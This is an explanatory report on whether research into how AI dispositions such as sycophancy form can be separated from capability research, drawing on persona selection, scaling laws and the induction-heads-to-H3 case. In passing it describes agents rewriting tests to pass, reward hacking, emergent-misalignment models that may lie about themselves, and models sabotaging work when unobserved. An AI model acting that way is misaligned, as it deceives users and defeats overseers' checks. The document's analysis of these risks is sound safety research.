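# Whether research on how AI dispositions form can be kept apart from research on how capabilities form

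## Background: how training gives a model abilities and tendencies

Training gives an AI model abilities, such as writing code or solving equations, and tendencies in how it uses them, such as flattering people or admitting doubt. Researchers call the abilities capabilities and the tendencies propensities or dispositions, among other names. Some AI safety researchers study how harmful dispositions arise during training and how developers can remove them. Some of these researchers also worry that AI is becoming powerful too fast, so they would like to publish what they learn about dispositions without helping anyone build a more powerful model. Whether they can do so depends partly on how training works.

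### The stages of training

The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. A training algorithm sets the weights by feeding the network examples, measuring its error and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error.

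Developers train a model in stages, starting with pre-training, in which the network practises prediction on billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has already learned a great deal. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network will do badly at continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 unless it has learned something like long multiplication. It also learns about people, because predicting the next post in a forum argument is easier with a model of the person arguing, including their temper and aims. A base model can therefore simulate many personas, meaning characters with typical traits.

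Post-training turns the base model into a product. One method is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores may come from people who judge the answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards).

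There is a good deal of truth in the view that skills come from pre-training and tendencies from post-training. Marks and colleagues argue that pre-training gives a model its skills and a full range of characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. They cite interpretability research, which studies the insides of networks and has found that many internal features represent similar concepts before and after post-training. They also cite emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth, is also consistent with this view. Human raters tend to give higher marks to answers that affirm the user, and training on those marks rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

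But the division fails in both directions. For skills, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Marks and colleagues say it is very poorly understood how much post-training creates new abilities and how much it draws out existing ones, and they cite evidence each way. In one study, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pre-training data. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles appeared to acquire the skill from scratch.

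*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, describes experiments that controlled what a model was exposed to at every stage of training. Reinforcement learning could extend a skill to new contexts, as long as pre-training had included at least a little exposure to them. With the same total computation, adding mid-training, a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning, beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard tasks unlike those in training. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly suggests that mid-training supplies missing elementary skills, which reinforcement learning then combines and amplifies. If that is right, post-training does raise what a model can do, but only where earlier stages have provided the skills and exposure it builds on.

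Tendencies come partly from pre-training. Marks and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Tice and colleagues raised the share of pre-training text that described AI systems behaving badly. After post-training, the resulting assistant behaved worse, while a larger share of text about well-behaved AI made it behave better. Every stage of training shapes both abilities and tendencies, often through the same algorithm, so a researcher cannot confine their work to dispositions just by studying post-training.

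### Capability, disposition and elicitation

Suppose a model agrees when a user says that 18 − 12 = 5, but answers 6 when a user asks without offering an opinion. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses this example, and its main experiments examine only questions that the model has been shown to answer correctly under neutral wording. Without this restriction, a model that cannot subtract would look the same as one that can but goes along with the user anyway.

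In this report, a capability is something a model can do when people prompt it well or train it to try its best, such as subtraction. A disposition is what the model tends to do by default, among the things it can do, such as going along with the user. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a single model, makes nearly the same distinction between the tasks a model can complete and the behaviours it may show while completing them.

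Models also show this kind of deference outside toy sums. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four leading models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly, then added a claim in favour of a wrong option, sometimes as the user's own belief. The models often switched their answers. In a further comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. On half of the questions in that comparison, the model had started out wrong and the suggestion was right, so these percentages are not pure error rates.

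The difference between the two properties also has a mathematical form. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from item response theory, a branch of the statistics of testing. It gives the probability that a test-taker succeeds on a question as

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a sets how sharply success rises with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a disposition, they argue, a question needs a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and the probability of success becomes proportional to

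σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

which is high only when θ lies between the limits. Their illustration is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the even chance is the best bet. A model that is too cautious takes the sure $10, and a reckless one takes the long shot, though either may be perfectly able to do the sum.

To test the idea, the researchers pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on traits such as risk aversion, and used questions easy enough that skill would not decide the result. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and capabilities and dispositions together predicted success better than either did separately. This is decent evidence that the distinction tracks something measurable, at least for tendencies that experimenters induce. But the mathematics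 makes a sharp border harder to defend. As the upper limit b₂ goes to infinity, the second factor becomes 1 and the formula for a disposition turns into the formula for a capability. On this account, the difference between the two is whether having too much of the trait can cause failure on a task.

Evaluators can only infer a model's capabilities from how it performs on a given occasion, with a particular prompt and set of tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adopts the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression under given conditions. For example, a base model may be unable to answer a test in the required format even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show the relevant competence.

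Elicitation means trying to get the best performance from a model through better prompts, tools, more computing time or some fine-tuning. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, in which the quality of elicitation affected performance on certain tasks much more than moving from one version of a model to another. The paper argues that a statement about what a model can do describes only a test set-up unless it comes with an account of the elicitation used.

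Much elicitation consists of changing dispositions. If a model abandons long tasks early, or declines them, a little fine-tuning may remove the habit and raise its score. By the definitions above, the model's capability has not changed, because it already had the ability. But a company that couldn't use that ability before may consider the change a gain in capability.

### Models, findings and uses

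Asking whether dispositions and capabilities "can be separated" can mean three things. The first is whether they are distinct properties of a model, so that, for example, its tendency to agree and its ability to subtract could each change without the other. The second is whether research findings about them differ in content or are the same knowledge under two labels. A disposition finding is a result about how a tendency arises, spreads or disappears in training, while a capability finding is a result about how a skill arises or how to get more of it with the same resources. The third is whether a disposition finding, whatever it is about, helps people build a more capable model. The amount of such help is its capability uplift.

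A second experiment by Shapira and colleagues shows that the answers can differ within a single study. In two small open models, each with billions of weights, they set 1,000 weights to zero, choosing those that contributed most to sycophantic answers and sparing those that mattered for ordinary ones. Sycophancy fell, and scores on reading, factual recall and coding stayed close to the original, but the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. In the models themselves, then, sycophancy could be separated fairly cleanly from general skill, but not from the useful habit of revising an answer in the light of evidence. In content, the result belongs with research on dispositions, but it also describes how a model weighs new information, which a capability researcher might well count as part of the subject. As for use, the experiment doesn't establish that a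 team building a stronger model would gain from reading about it, or would learn more from it than from a cheap experiment of its own.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A car's speed and steering are different properties, but a study of tyre grip informs both. Similarly, one theory of how networks generalize from their training examples might explain both skills and tendencies, even if the two are distinct in the finished model. A finding can also overlap heavily with capability research without helping capability researchers, because they already know it. Whether disposition findings can be published safely depends on what they contain and how they are used, and evidence about the inside of models is only indirectly relevant.

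### Why the question has practical weight

For most of the field's history, human researchers' working hours limited how many findings of either kind appeared, but that limit is loosening. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code entering the company's codebase. It also describes a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measure was the gap between the weak model's performance by itself and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, with computing costs of about $18,000.

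The method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those companies sell, and people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, and at $18,000 for such a result, a laboratory could afford many more. The project also shows why the two kinds of research are hard to separate, because its purpose was safety, but a way to get strong performance out of weak supervision is a training method that a developer with no interest in safety might also want.

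Anthropic would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that alignment research, the work of making AI behave as intended, can keep up. During 2026, leaders and staff of AI companies called for pacing capability progress. Such plans assume that safety research can continue while capability progress slows or stops. If findings about dispositions also advance capability research, thousands of automated researchers studying dispositions during a slowdown would be undoing it.

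People disagree about how likely research on dispositions is to advance capabilities. Some think findings about dispositions contain little that capability researchers can use. Others think both kinds of finding depend on the same understanding of how training generalizes, so nobody can produce one without the other. A separate worry is that correcting a bad disposition in an existing model makes it fit to sell and rely on, which speeds up AI development even if the model's best performance doesn't improve.

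## The view that disposition findings give little help to capability research

Some researchers think they can learn how to make AI behave better without also learning how to make it more powerful, if they choose carefully what to study. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gave an early and detailed version of this view. A more recent theory of how training shapes a model's character gives a reason it might be true.

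### Capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capabilities" for abilities such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and making sequences of decisions in typical environments. When work intended to improve safety also raises these abilities, they call the increase a capabilities externality. Suppose researchers want a model to notice unusual inputs so that it can ask a person for help. They could invent a better way to spot such inputs or build a more accurate model, which would probably spot more of them too. Either would raise the score on the safety test, but the more accurate model would also advance general capabilities.

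A more intelligent model makes fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage if it has bad aims or somebody misuses it. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, rather than safety scores alone. This means measuring a method's effect on both the safety goal and a standard test of general ability, such as ImageNet for image recognition. They add that safety researchers have little reason to advance capabilities, since many other people already do and plenty of neglected safety problems don't require it.

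The approach assumes that good behaviour and intelligence are separable. Hendrycks and Mazeika appeal to the philosophical distinction between moral and intellectual virtues, since someone can be learned and quick-witted without being honest or kind. But they think some research on what models tend to do can be harmful. For example, companies often train models on users' preferences and describe this as teaching them human values. Users prefer smarter models, so this training can raise general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika also count helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions among the goals of capability research, although a model's willingness to help is a disposition in this report's sense. They claim that researchers can study some tendencies, such as honesty or an aversion to power, with few externalities.

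Their treatment of honesty shows how they draw the line. They divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (having the right level of confidence) and honesty, which means saying only what one holds to be true. A model that has learned that 18 − 12 = 5, and says so, is honest but inaccurate. Improving its arithmetic would be ordinary capability research, but stopping it from saying things it holds to be false would not. A companion list of open problems from 2022, which Hendrycks co-wrote, gives honesty three points out of three for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability. According to the list, externalities are much easier to avoid for honesty than for truthfulness. The one risk it mentions is that a lie detector could uncover knowledge hidden in a model and so help people get more advanced performance out of it.

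Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire, the x-risk sheet, for researchers to fill in about their own papers. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) Six of its 15 questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities:

- How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities?
- How might it speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer?
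- Does it advance tasks that capability researchers usually study?
- Does it help with general goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency?
- In humans, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill in question?
- Does the safety benefit come from advancing other capabilities or the study of AI?

Research on honesty does well on most of these questions. Lie detection is the obvious answer to the one about speeding up capabilities. The questions are useful prompts, but researchers assess their own work, and most answers are ticked boxes rather than amounts. One worked example is a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To run their experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers had modified a widely used software library to generate text more efficiently from GPT-2, an early language model. They acknowledged that this contributed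 to capability research, but left the box for general goals empty because other tools already gave similar speed-ups. They were probably right, but readers can't check this from the sheet.

### The argument from selection

The framework sorts research topics by their likely side effects. A more general argument defines a disposition as what a model tends to do among the things it can do. If pre-training has taught a model to write both flattering and frank answers, then sycophancy means giving the flattering ones by default. Someone who discovers why training favours flattery has learned how training selects one existing behaviour over another, which would be of little use to a developer who wants to give a model skills it lacks.

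The main theory behind this argument is the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues set it out in four steps:

1. Pre-training teaches the network a range of personas and how likely each is to appear. This includes various possibilities for what the Assistant is like.
2. Each post-training example acts as evidence about the Assistant. Personas that would probably have given the answer in the example gain weight, and the others lose it.
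3. The result is a new set of weights rather than one fixed character, so the conversation and chance can still affect which persona appears.
4. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished product behaves, so people can predict its behaviour by asking what such a character would do.

The second step resembles Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence:

new weight of a persona ∝ old weight × probability that this persona would give the answer.

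For example, suppose a network has only two candidates for the Assistant, a frank expert with a weight of 90% and a flatterer with a weight of 10%. Developers then train it on an example in which the Assistant agrees with a user's wrong sum. If the flatterer would do this 90% of the time and the expert 5% of the time, the flatterer's weight rises to 67% after this example and 97% after a second such example. (These numbers are invented, and real training changes a model much more gradually.) The network can still simulate the expert, and the expert can still do arithmetic, so training has changed only how often the expert appears.

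The theory makes sense of some odd results. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then sometimes answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses those bird names is more likely to be writing in that period. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German, but on no examples of German answers. When they told the model to be Pangolin, it answered in German. The model already knew German and learned from the fine-tuning only when to use it.

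Marks and colleagues are confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but not that it explains everything. They accept that post-training adds some abilities. For example, Claude has to learn the special format for calling outside software in post-training, because no persona from pre-training knows it. They expect much larger amounts of post-training to leave more room for new behaviour that doesn't come from any persona. But post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they did not notice the theory becoming less useful.

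The selected character may also be less coherent than the theory suggests. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned an open model separately on six kinds of harmful example, then asked each resulting model whether it more closely resembled a description of a well-behaved AI or a badly behaved one. The models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice chose the badly behaved AI in 96–100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice chose the well-behaved one every time, even though the worst of their ten answers was harmful for most of the test questions. These models might have a malicious character that lies about itself, but the theory doesn't predict which training data will produce which pattern. This makes the theory less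 useful for forecasting behaviour. It weakens the argument from selection less, because that argument requires only that the model could already produce the harmful behaviour.

A more serious difficulty is that selecting among a model's characters can improve its performance. A base model has seen both good and bad code, and it often writes mediocre code because that is a likely continuation of the text. Marks and colleagues explain that post-training can make good code the default without teaching the model much about programming. This elicits an existing capability rather than adding a new one, but any developer would want to know how to bring out the best programmer among a model's characters. Defenders of the view can reply that developers already know how to do this, by training on good answers and rewarding programs that run. I think that reply works for programming, where success is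 easy to check, but it is weaker for skills like research judgement, where good examples and reliable checks are scarce and a new method of selection might help a lot.

### What developers could do with each kind of finding

A practical way to compare the two kinds of finding is to ask what a developer who read about one today could do tomorrow.

Scaling laws are an obvious example of a capability finding. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many small training runs and use to predict how well a larger model will do. A common form is

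L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of weights and D is the amount of training text. The runs supply the values of the other letters. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. Since the cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D, a developer with a fixed budget can calculate how to divide it between a larger model and more text. The next day, they could change the plan for their next big run and expect a better model for the same money. The companion list that Hendrycks co-wrote names the study of scaling laws as a kind of "understanding models" that may have capabilities externalities.

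Research on reinforcement learning with checkable answers can guide developers just as directly. In the Carnegie Mellon experiments of 2025, adding mid-training worked better than using the same computation for reinforcement learning alone. A developer who had planned to use only reinforcement learning could move some of the computation to mid-training, and check that the pre-training text contained at least a little of each context in which they wanted the model to use its skills. The experiments were controlled, so the gain in a commercial model might be smaller, but the developer would know what to try.

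One finding is that raters' preference for affirming answers helps to produce sycophancy. A developer could respond by asking raters to check the facts first, or by adding training examples in which the best answer contradicts the user. The model would then keep its correct answers more often when users disagreed with it. But it still couldn't solve the problems that it couldn't solve before when asked in neutral terms.

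The comparison supports the view, but not fully, because human ratings also teach models what counts as a good essay or a sound analysis. If developers learn from a finding that raters reward agreement instead of quality, they can correct training data that is worse than they thought, which could improve a model's skills as well as its dispositions. How much this helps would depend on how far the developer relies on human ratings rather than automatic checks.

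### From induction heads to H3

People who doubt that safety research stays separate from capability research sometimes cite the discovery of induction heads. The finding concerns how a skill arises, but it came from interpretability research, which many safety researchers value as a way to detect deception and other hidden problems. In a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, components called attention heads compare each token (a word or part of a word) with earlier ones and collect relevant information from them. An induction head looks for an earlier appearance of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If "Mrs Ramsay" has already appeared in a novel, the head helps the model predict "Ramsay" after the next "Mrs".

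In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that these heads form in the same phase of training in which models become much better at in-context learning, the ability to use information from earlier in the text. They warned that both changes might have a common cause, such as the network learning to combine the work of different layers. They also thought the case for induction heads as the main source of in-context learning was stronger for that phase than for the end of training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer contexts delay the heads' appearance, so a developer might try starting with shorter texts.

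*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the discovery led to a real advance in capabilities, a new network design called H3. The design addresses a weakness of attention, which is that its cost grows with the square of the length of the text, because the model compares every token with every other. A state space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, x, and updates it with each new token, u:

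xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ.

This is cheaper for long texts, but in 2022 such models were considerably worse than Transformers at predicting language.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, investigated why, using two artificial tasks. They attributed to Olsson and colleagues the claim that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most of Transformers' in-context learning. In the induction head task, a model reads a sequence of 30 symbols in which a special marker appears twice. After the second marker, it has to recall the symbol that followed the first. Small attention models scored 100%, while two existing state space designs scored 35.6% and 6.8%. Random guessing would score 5%. Fu and colleagues concluded that the existing designs could not reliably remember what had followed a particular event or compare distant tokens.

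They then designed H3 to do both. One component keeps a record of the most recent tokens, and another can store information for the rest of the text. The layer multiplies their outputs by signals derived from the input, which allows it to compare tokens. H3 scored 100% on the induction head task. On ordinary web text, it reached a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a Transformer of similar size and 24.0 for the better of the two older designs. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

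Induction heads did influence the design of H3, but they were only one of several influences. Fu and colleagues took the multiplication from linear attention, an existing variant of attention that needs less computation, and they built on years of work on state space models. They also needed FlashConv, a separate algorithm for running the design quickly on modern chips. They took from Olsson and colleagues a test that revealed what other designs lacked, not an account of how training produces induction heads. Their best model kept two ordinary attention layers and reached a perplexity of 19.6, one point better than the Transformer. But one of the older designs reached 19.8 with the same two attention layers added, so most of the advantage over the Transformer didn't depend on the new layer.

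H3's later influence is harder to judge. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, describes H3 as the first to close most of the gap with attention, and FlashConv as a direct ancestor of later software for running such models efficiently. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that no advance inspired by interpretability had contributed to the best models of the day. The comment predates Mamba, a successor to H3. Companies such as Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Some influence on commercial systems is therefore likely, but nobody has shown how much later Mamba would have appeared without the work on induction heads.

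The case exposes a weakness in the 2022 ratings. The list that Hendrycks co-wrote describes research on models' inner workings as having no impact on capabilities at the time, and Fu and colleagues published H3 that December. But the case arguably supports a narrower version of the view. Another commenter on the post pointed out that Anthropic's research had tried to understand Transformers in general, and recommended studying models' values instead, because any use for the results would then probably be in alignment. Induction heads are part of how a model acquires a skill, so they naturally interested people who wanted to build that skill into other networks. A study of why a model flatters people would have helped Fu and colleagues much less. However, a reply to that comment noted that broad research is more likely to reveal problems that nobody knew to look for.

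### The size of the help

Even if all of this is right, it shows only that disposition findings and capability findings are about different things, not how much disposition findings help capability research. A scaling law is plainly more useful to a capability researcher than an explanation of sycophancy, but that doesn't tell us whether the explanation would advance their work by a month, a day or not at all. To find out, someone would have to estimate how much computing power a developer would need to get the same improvement without the finding, and how soon others would have discovered it anyway.

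A few examples give this view little support because the benefits of research are so uneven. Most proposed improvements to AI never reach a leading model, while a few, such as attention, change the whole field. Ten findings about dispositions that didn't help capability research would therefore be weak evidence about the next thousand. The commenter who doubted H3's importance accepted a version of this point, writing that each case gives very little information and that a single successful advance could have a very large effect.

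The total benefit to capability research also depends on the number of findings. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote their questionnaire for people who would publish a few papers a year and could think about each one. Automated researchers could produce thousands, in which case even a small average benefit could add up to a large one. The argument from selection gives a reason to expect a low average, but it doesn't provide the estimate needed to calculate the total.

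## The view that the two kinds of understanding cannot be separated

The argument from selection depends on a difference between learning how a model acquires abilities and learning why it uses some of them by default. Critics think that anyone who studies training closely enough will learn about both. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker goes further in *AI Alignment is the Default*, writing that "alignment research is simply capabilities research, patching particular bugs in the system". He was criticising AI 2040, a proposal to pause AI at a high level of capability, use it to research alignment and only then continue.

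Decker compares the work to aviation safety, where engineers have no grand theory of crashes but find metal fatigue in an engine, require inspections and move on to the next fault. *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, a reply to the post, describes demons who beat a human captive until he obeys, then plan to make him stronger than they are. They can learn little from his obedience while he is weak about what he'll do once he is stronger. If AI is like the captive, safety requires some knowledge that people won't get by patching faults as they appear.

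Other critics doubt the separation for more careful reasons. Some point out that a single learning process produces both skills and tendencies. Others think the faults that make a model unsafe also make it less useful, or that the effect of a finding depends on who applies it.

### One learning process

A training algorithm adjusts the same weights for a lesson in arithmetic as for a lesson in manners. In symbols,

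trained model = f(starting weights, training data, training method).

Someone who fully understood how training turns data into a model's behavior could predict both the skills and the tendencies that any training data would produce. On this argument, a true explanation of why a model learned to flatter people also partly explains how training generalizes, and so how models learn skills.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, supports this view with examples from the history of science. Physicists studying the motions of the stars found laws that also govern objects on Earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that apply to all life. Ngo expects big advances in understanding neural networks to have many uses too. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour broadly, is some evidence that general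 rules govern how tendencies spread.

A recent finding about capabilities shows how the overlap could arise. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes experiments by Huang and colleagues, who trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights. They mixed two artificial tasks, comparing numbers and a kind of clock arithmetic, into ordinary text at different frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks reliably. In small models, updates from common material kept erasing what the model had learned from rare examples. Large models had mostly mastered the common material, so updates from it interfered less. A developer who wants a small, cheap model to have a rare skill could therefore include more examples of that skill in the training data.

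This explanation doesn't depend on the rare lesson being a skill. If only a few examples show the Assistant admitting that it doesn't know something, a small model might forget them in the same way. Huang and colleagues tested only skills, so this is a guess. But if a safety researcher had discovered the mechanism first, while studying honesty, capability researchers would have learned from the paper how to train better small models.

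Most disposition findings are much less general than this. The finding that human raters reward agreement is as much about raters as about networks, and it wouldn't help anyone forecast how a model learns long division. Researchers can learn what f does with one kind of data without learning much about what it does with others. So the argument is weak for most individual findings but stronger for more general ones. This is awkward for safety researchers, who want general theories because they hope to predict the behaviour of future models.

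### A shared bottleneck

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests, and the agent rewrites the tests instead. The agent has ignored what the developer wanted, which is a safety problem, and it has also failed to repair the program. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, say current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise this cheating, known as reward hacking, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Any company that sells agents would like a reliable remedy. Reward hacking is an awkward example, however, because it is partly a skill.

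There are historical cases too. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) recalls working at OpenAI when colleagues were building WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. One of them presented it as an alignment project, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. The influence also ran the other way. Ngo cites Geoffrey Irving, then at OpenAI, who recalled that the team struggled to make language models follow instructions and then decided to make the models stronger.

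WebGPT is weaker evidence against separating the two kinds of research than it first appears. Looking things up improves a model's accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika distinguish accuracy from honesty for this reason. Someone applying their definitions strictly would have classed WebGPT as at least partly capability research. Irving's recollection is harder to answer, because following instructions is a disposition as well as a skill, and the team apparently needed a stronger model.

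More recent models also fit the idea of a shared bottleneck. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, including compliance with developers' written specifications of their behaviour. But developers have also spent more effort on alignment over time, so the trend doesn't show whether one improvement caused the other. The same post describes the improvement in alignment as too small for the higher stakes that come with greater capability, so stronger models don't solve the whole problem by themselves.

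A related dispute concerns conceptual reasoning, the philosophy-like thinking that people need when they can't run an experiment or write a proof. Some safety researchers want to improve this skill in AI before other skills so that models can help with alignment. Critics reply that capability research needs it too, since models that judge evidence badly and are unreliable on questions without known answers hold back both fields. They also doubt that the improvement would be limited to conceptual reasoning. Training on logic puzzles has improved models' performance on unrelated mathematics tests, and the prompt "let's think step by step" helped inspire today's reasoning models.

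williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, opposes the same plan for a different reason. The post describes weakness in conceptual reasoning as "almost orthogonal to overall capabilities", and as a large part of what stops somewhat misaligned models from scheming. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that improving conceptual reasoning would speed up AI research in general. People who oppose the plan therefore disagree about how much of the bottleneck is shared.

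Conceptual reasoning is a skill, so this dispute is about which capabilities to advance. Someone could think that improving it would be reckless and still expect research on misbehaviour to add little to capabilities. For example, researchers might find a way to make a model less likely to notice that it is being tested. This would make their safety tests more trustworthy without changing the work the model does for customers.

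*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates harms caused by incompetence from harms caused by misdirected competence. When a model invents a fact, it is both less safe and less useful, so safety researchers and product teams want the same fix. But a model might do excellent work for years, giving its customers no reason to complain, and sabotage that work only when it could get away with it. The bottleneck is shared mainly for faults that people notice in ordinary work, but many safety researchers worry most about faults that people might not notice.

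### Who uses a finding

Some critics are concerned more with who will use a finding than with what it describes. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. For instance, a method that teaches a model to refuse requests for help with weapons could also teach it to refuse questions about a banned political party. The paper does not call for an end to alignment research, partly because badly aligned models already harm people and will have more opportunities to do so as they act with less supervision.

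*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the size of this danger as an empirical question whose answer may vary by method. It recommends that technical alignment papers briefly assess how irresponsible or malicious people might use the work. It also proposes searching for safety methods that reduce the risk of an AI takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over a model's behaviour. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) goes further, arguing that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities and does nothing to make the world less vulnerable to dangerous technologies.

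These are good reasons to worry about publishing, but misuse is not the same as capability uplift. The censor changes whom the model obeys but doesn't make it able to solve harder problems. People with different aims can use the same finding, but its subject limits what any of them can do with it. Even a developer with bad motives couldn't use a study of flattery to decide how much text to buy for the next training run.

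The argument works better against people who want to classify research by its aims. Under one such proposal, alignment research is whatever researchers do primarily to make AI aligned. Ngo objects that readers would have to investigate a stranger's motives to classify a paper, and that someone could train one of the world's most powerful models in order to study its safety and call the whole project alignment research. Something like this has arguably happened. Ngo points out that Anthropic's first paper described its work on a general language assistant as tackling alignment directly, although Anthropic had to build the assistant before making it helpful, honest and harmless.

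### Ngo's classification

Ngo tried to save the distinction before giving up on it. He argued that alignment and capability are primarily properties of AI systems, and that using the same words to classify research causes problems. Researchers can't easily predict what a piece of research will lead to. They also disagree about which effects are good, since someone who expects alignment to be very difficult may consider most existing work useless or harmful. And most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capability research in the relevant sense, because it improves performance on a narrow application and is unlikely to generalize far.

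Ngo therefore proposed two other properties. One is a focus on the worst case, meaning rare and serious misbehaviour, rather than on average performance. The other is a scientific approach, which tries to understand how networks work rather than just make them work. Within science, Ngo prefers studying cognition, or what happens inside a model, to studying how training data affects its behaviour. Ngo compares this to psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists tried to explain language as responses to stimuli and could not account for people's ability to understand new sentences.

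Ngo's examples form a grid:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Building larger models | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Resisting inputs designed to cause failure |
| **Science of behaviour** | Studying training algorithms | Helping people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check | Limiting the harm that an untrustworthy model can do |
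| **Science of cognition** | Finding familiar concepts inside a network | Working out a network's internal mechanisms | Mathematical theory of goal-directed agents |

Ngo places capability research near the top left and alignment research near the bottom right, with a spectrum between them. He acknowledges that the exact placement of each field is subjective.

The grid is meant to identify research that helps prevent misalignment, and it is worse at identifying research with little capability uplift. The discovery of induction heads came from work on internal mechanisms, which is close to the favoured corner, yet it influenced the design of H3. A survey of how often raters reward flattery is about average behaviour, so it belongs closer to the capability corner, but it would be less useful to capability researchers. Preferring the study of cognition may even favour research with more capability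 uplift, because explanations of what happens inside a model tend to be more general, and general explanations are the most likely to apply to skills as well.

The focus on worst cases is a better basis for separating the two. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a similar contrast between mainstream AI research, which improves average performance, and alignment research, which must limit how bad the worst outcomes can be. If a model passes 99.9% of a safety test, the 0.1% it fails is more informative than the score. A finding about how such failures arise might make AI much safer while hardly changing its average performance.

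But rare failures matter more to developers as agents take on longer tasks. If a task has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of going right, the chance that all of them go right is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

A company selling such an agent would badly want to know where the remaining errors come from. Focusing on the worst case therefore works better for misbehaviour that needs unusual circumstances, such as a chance to escape supervision, than for mistakes that could happen at any step.

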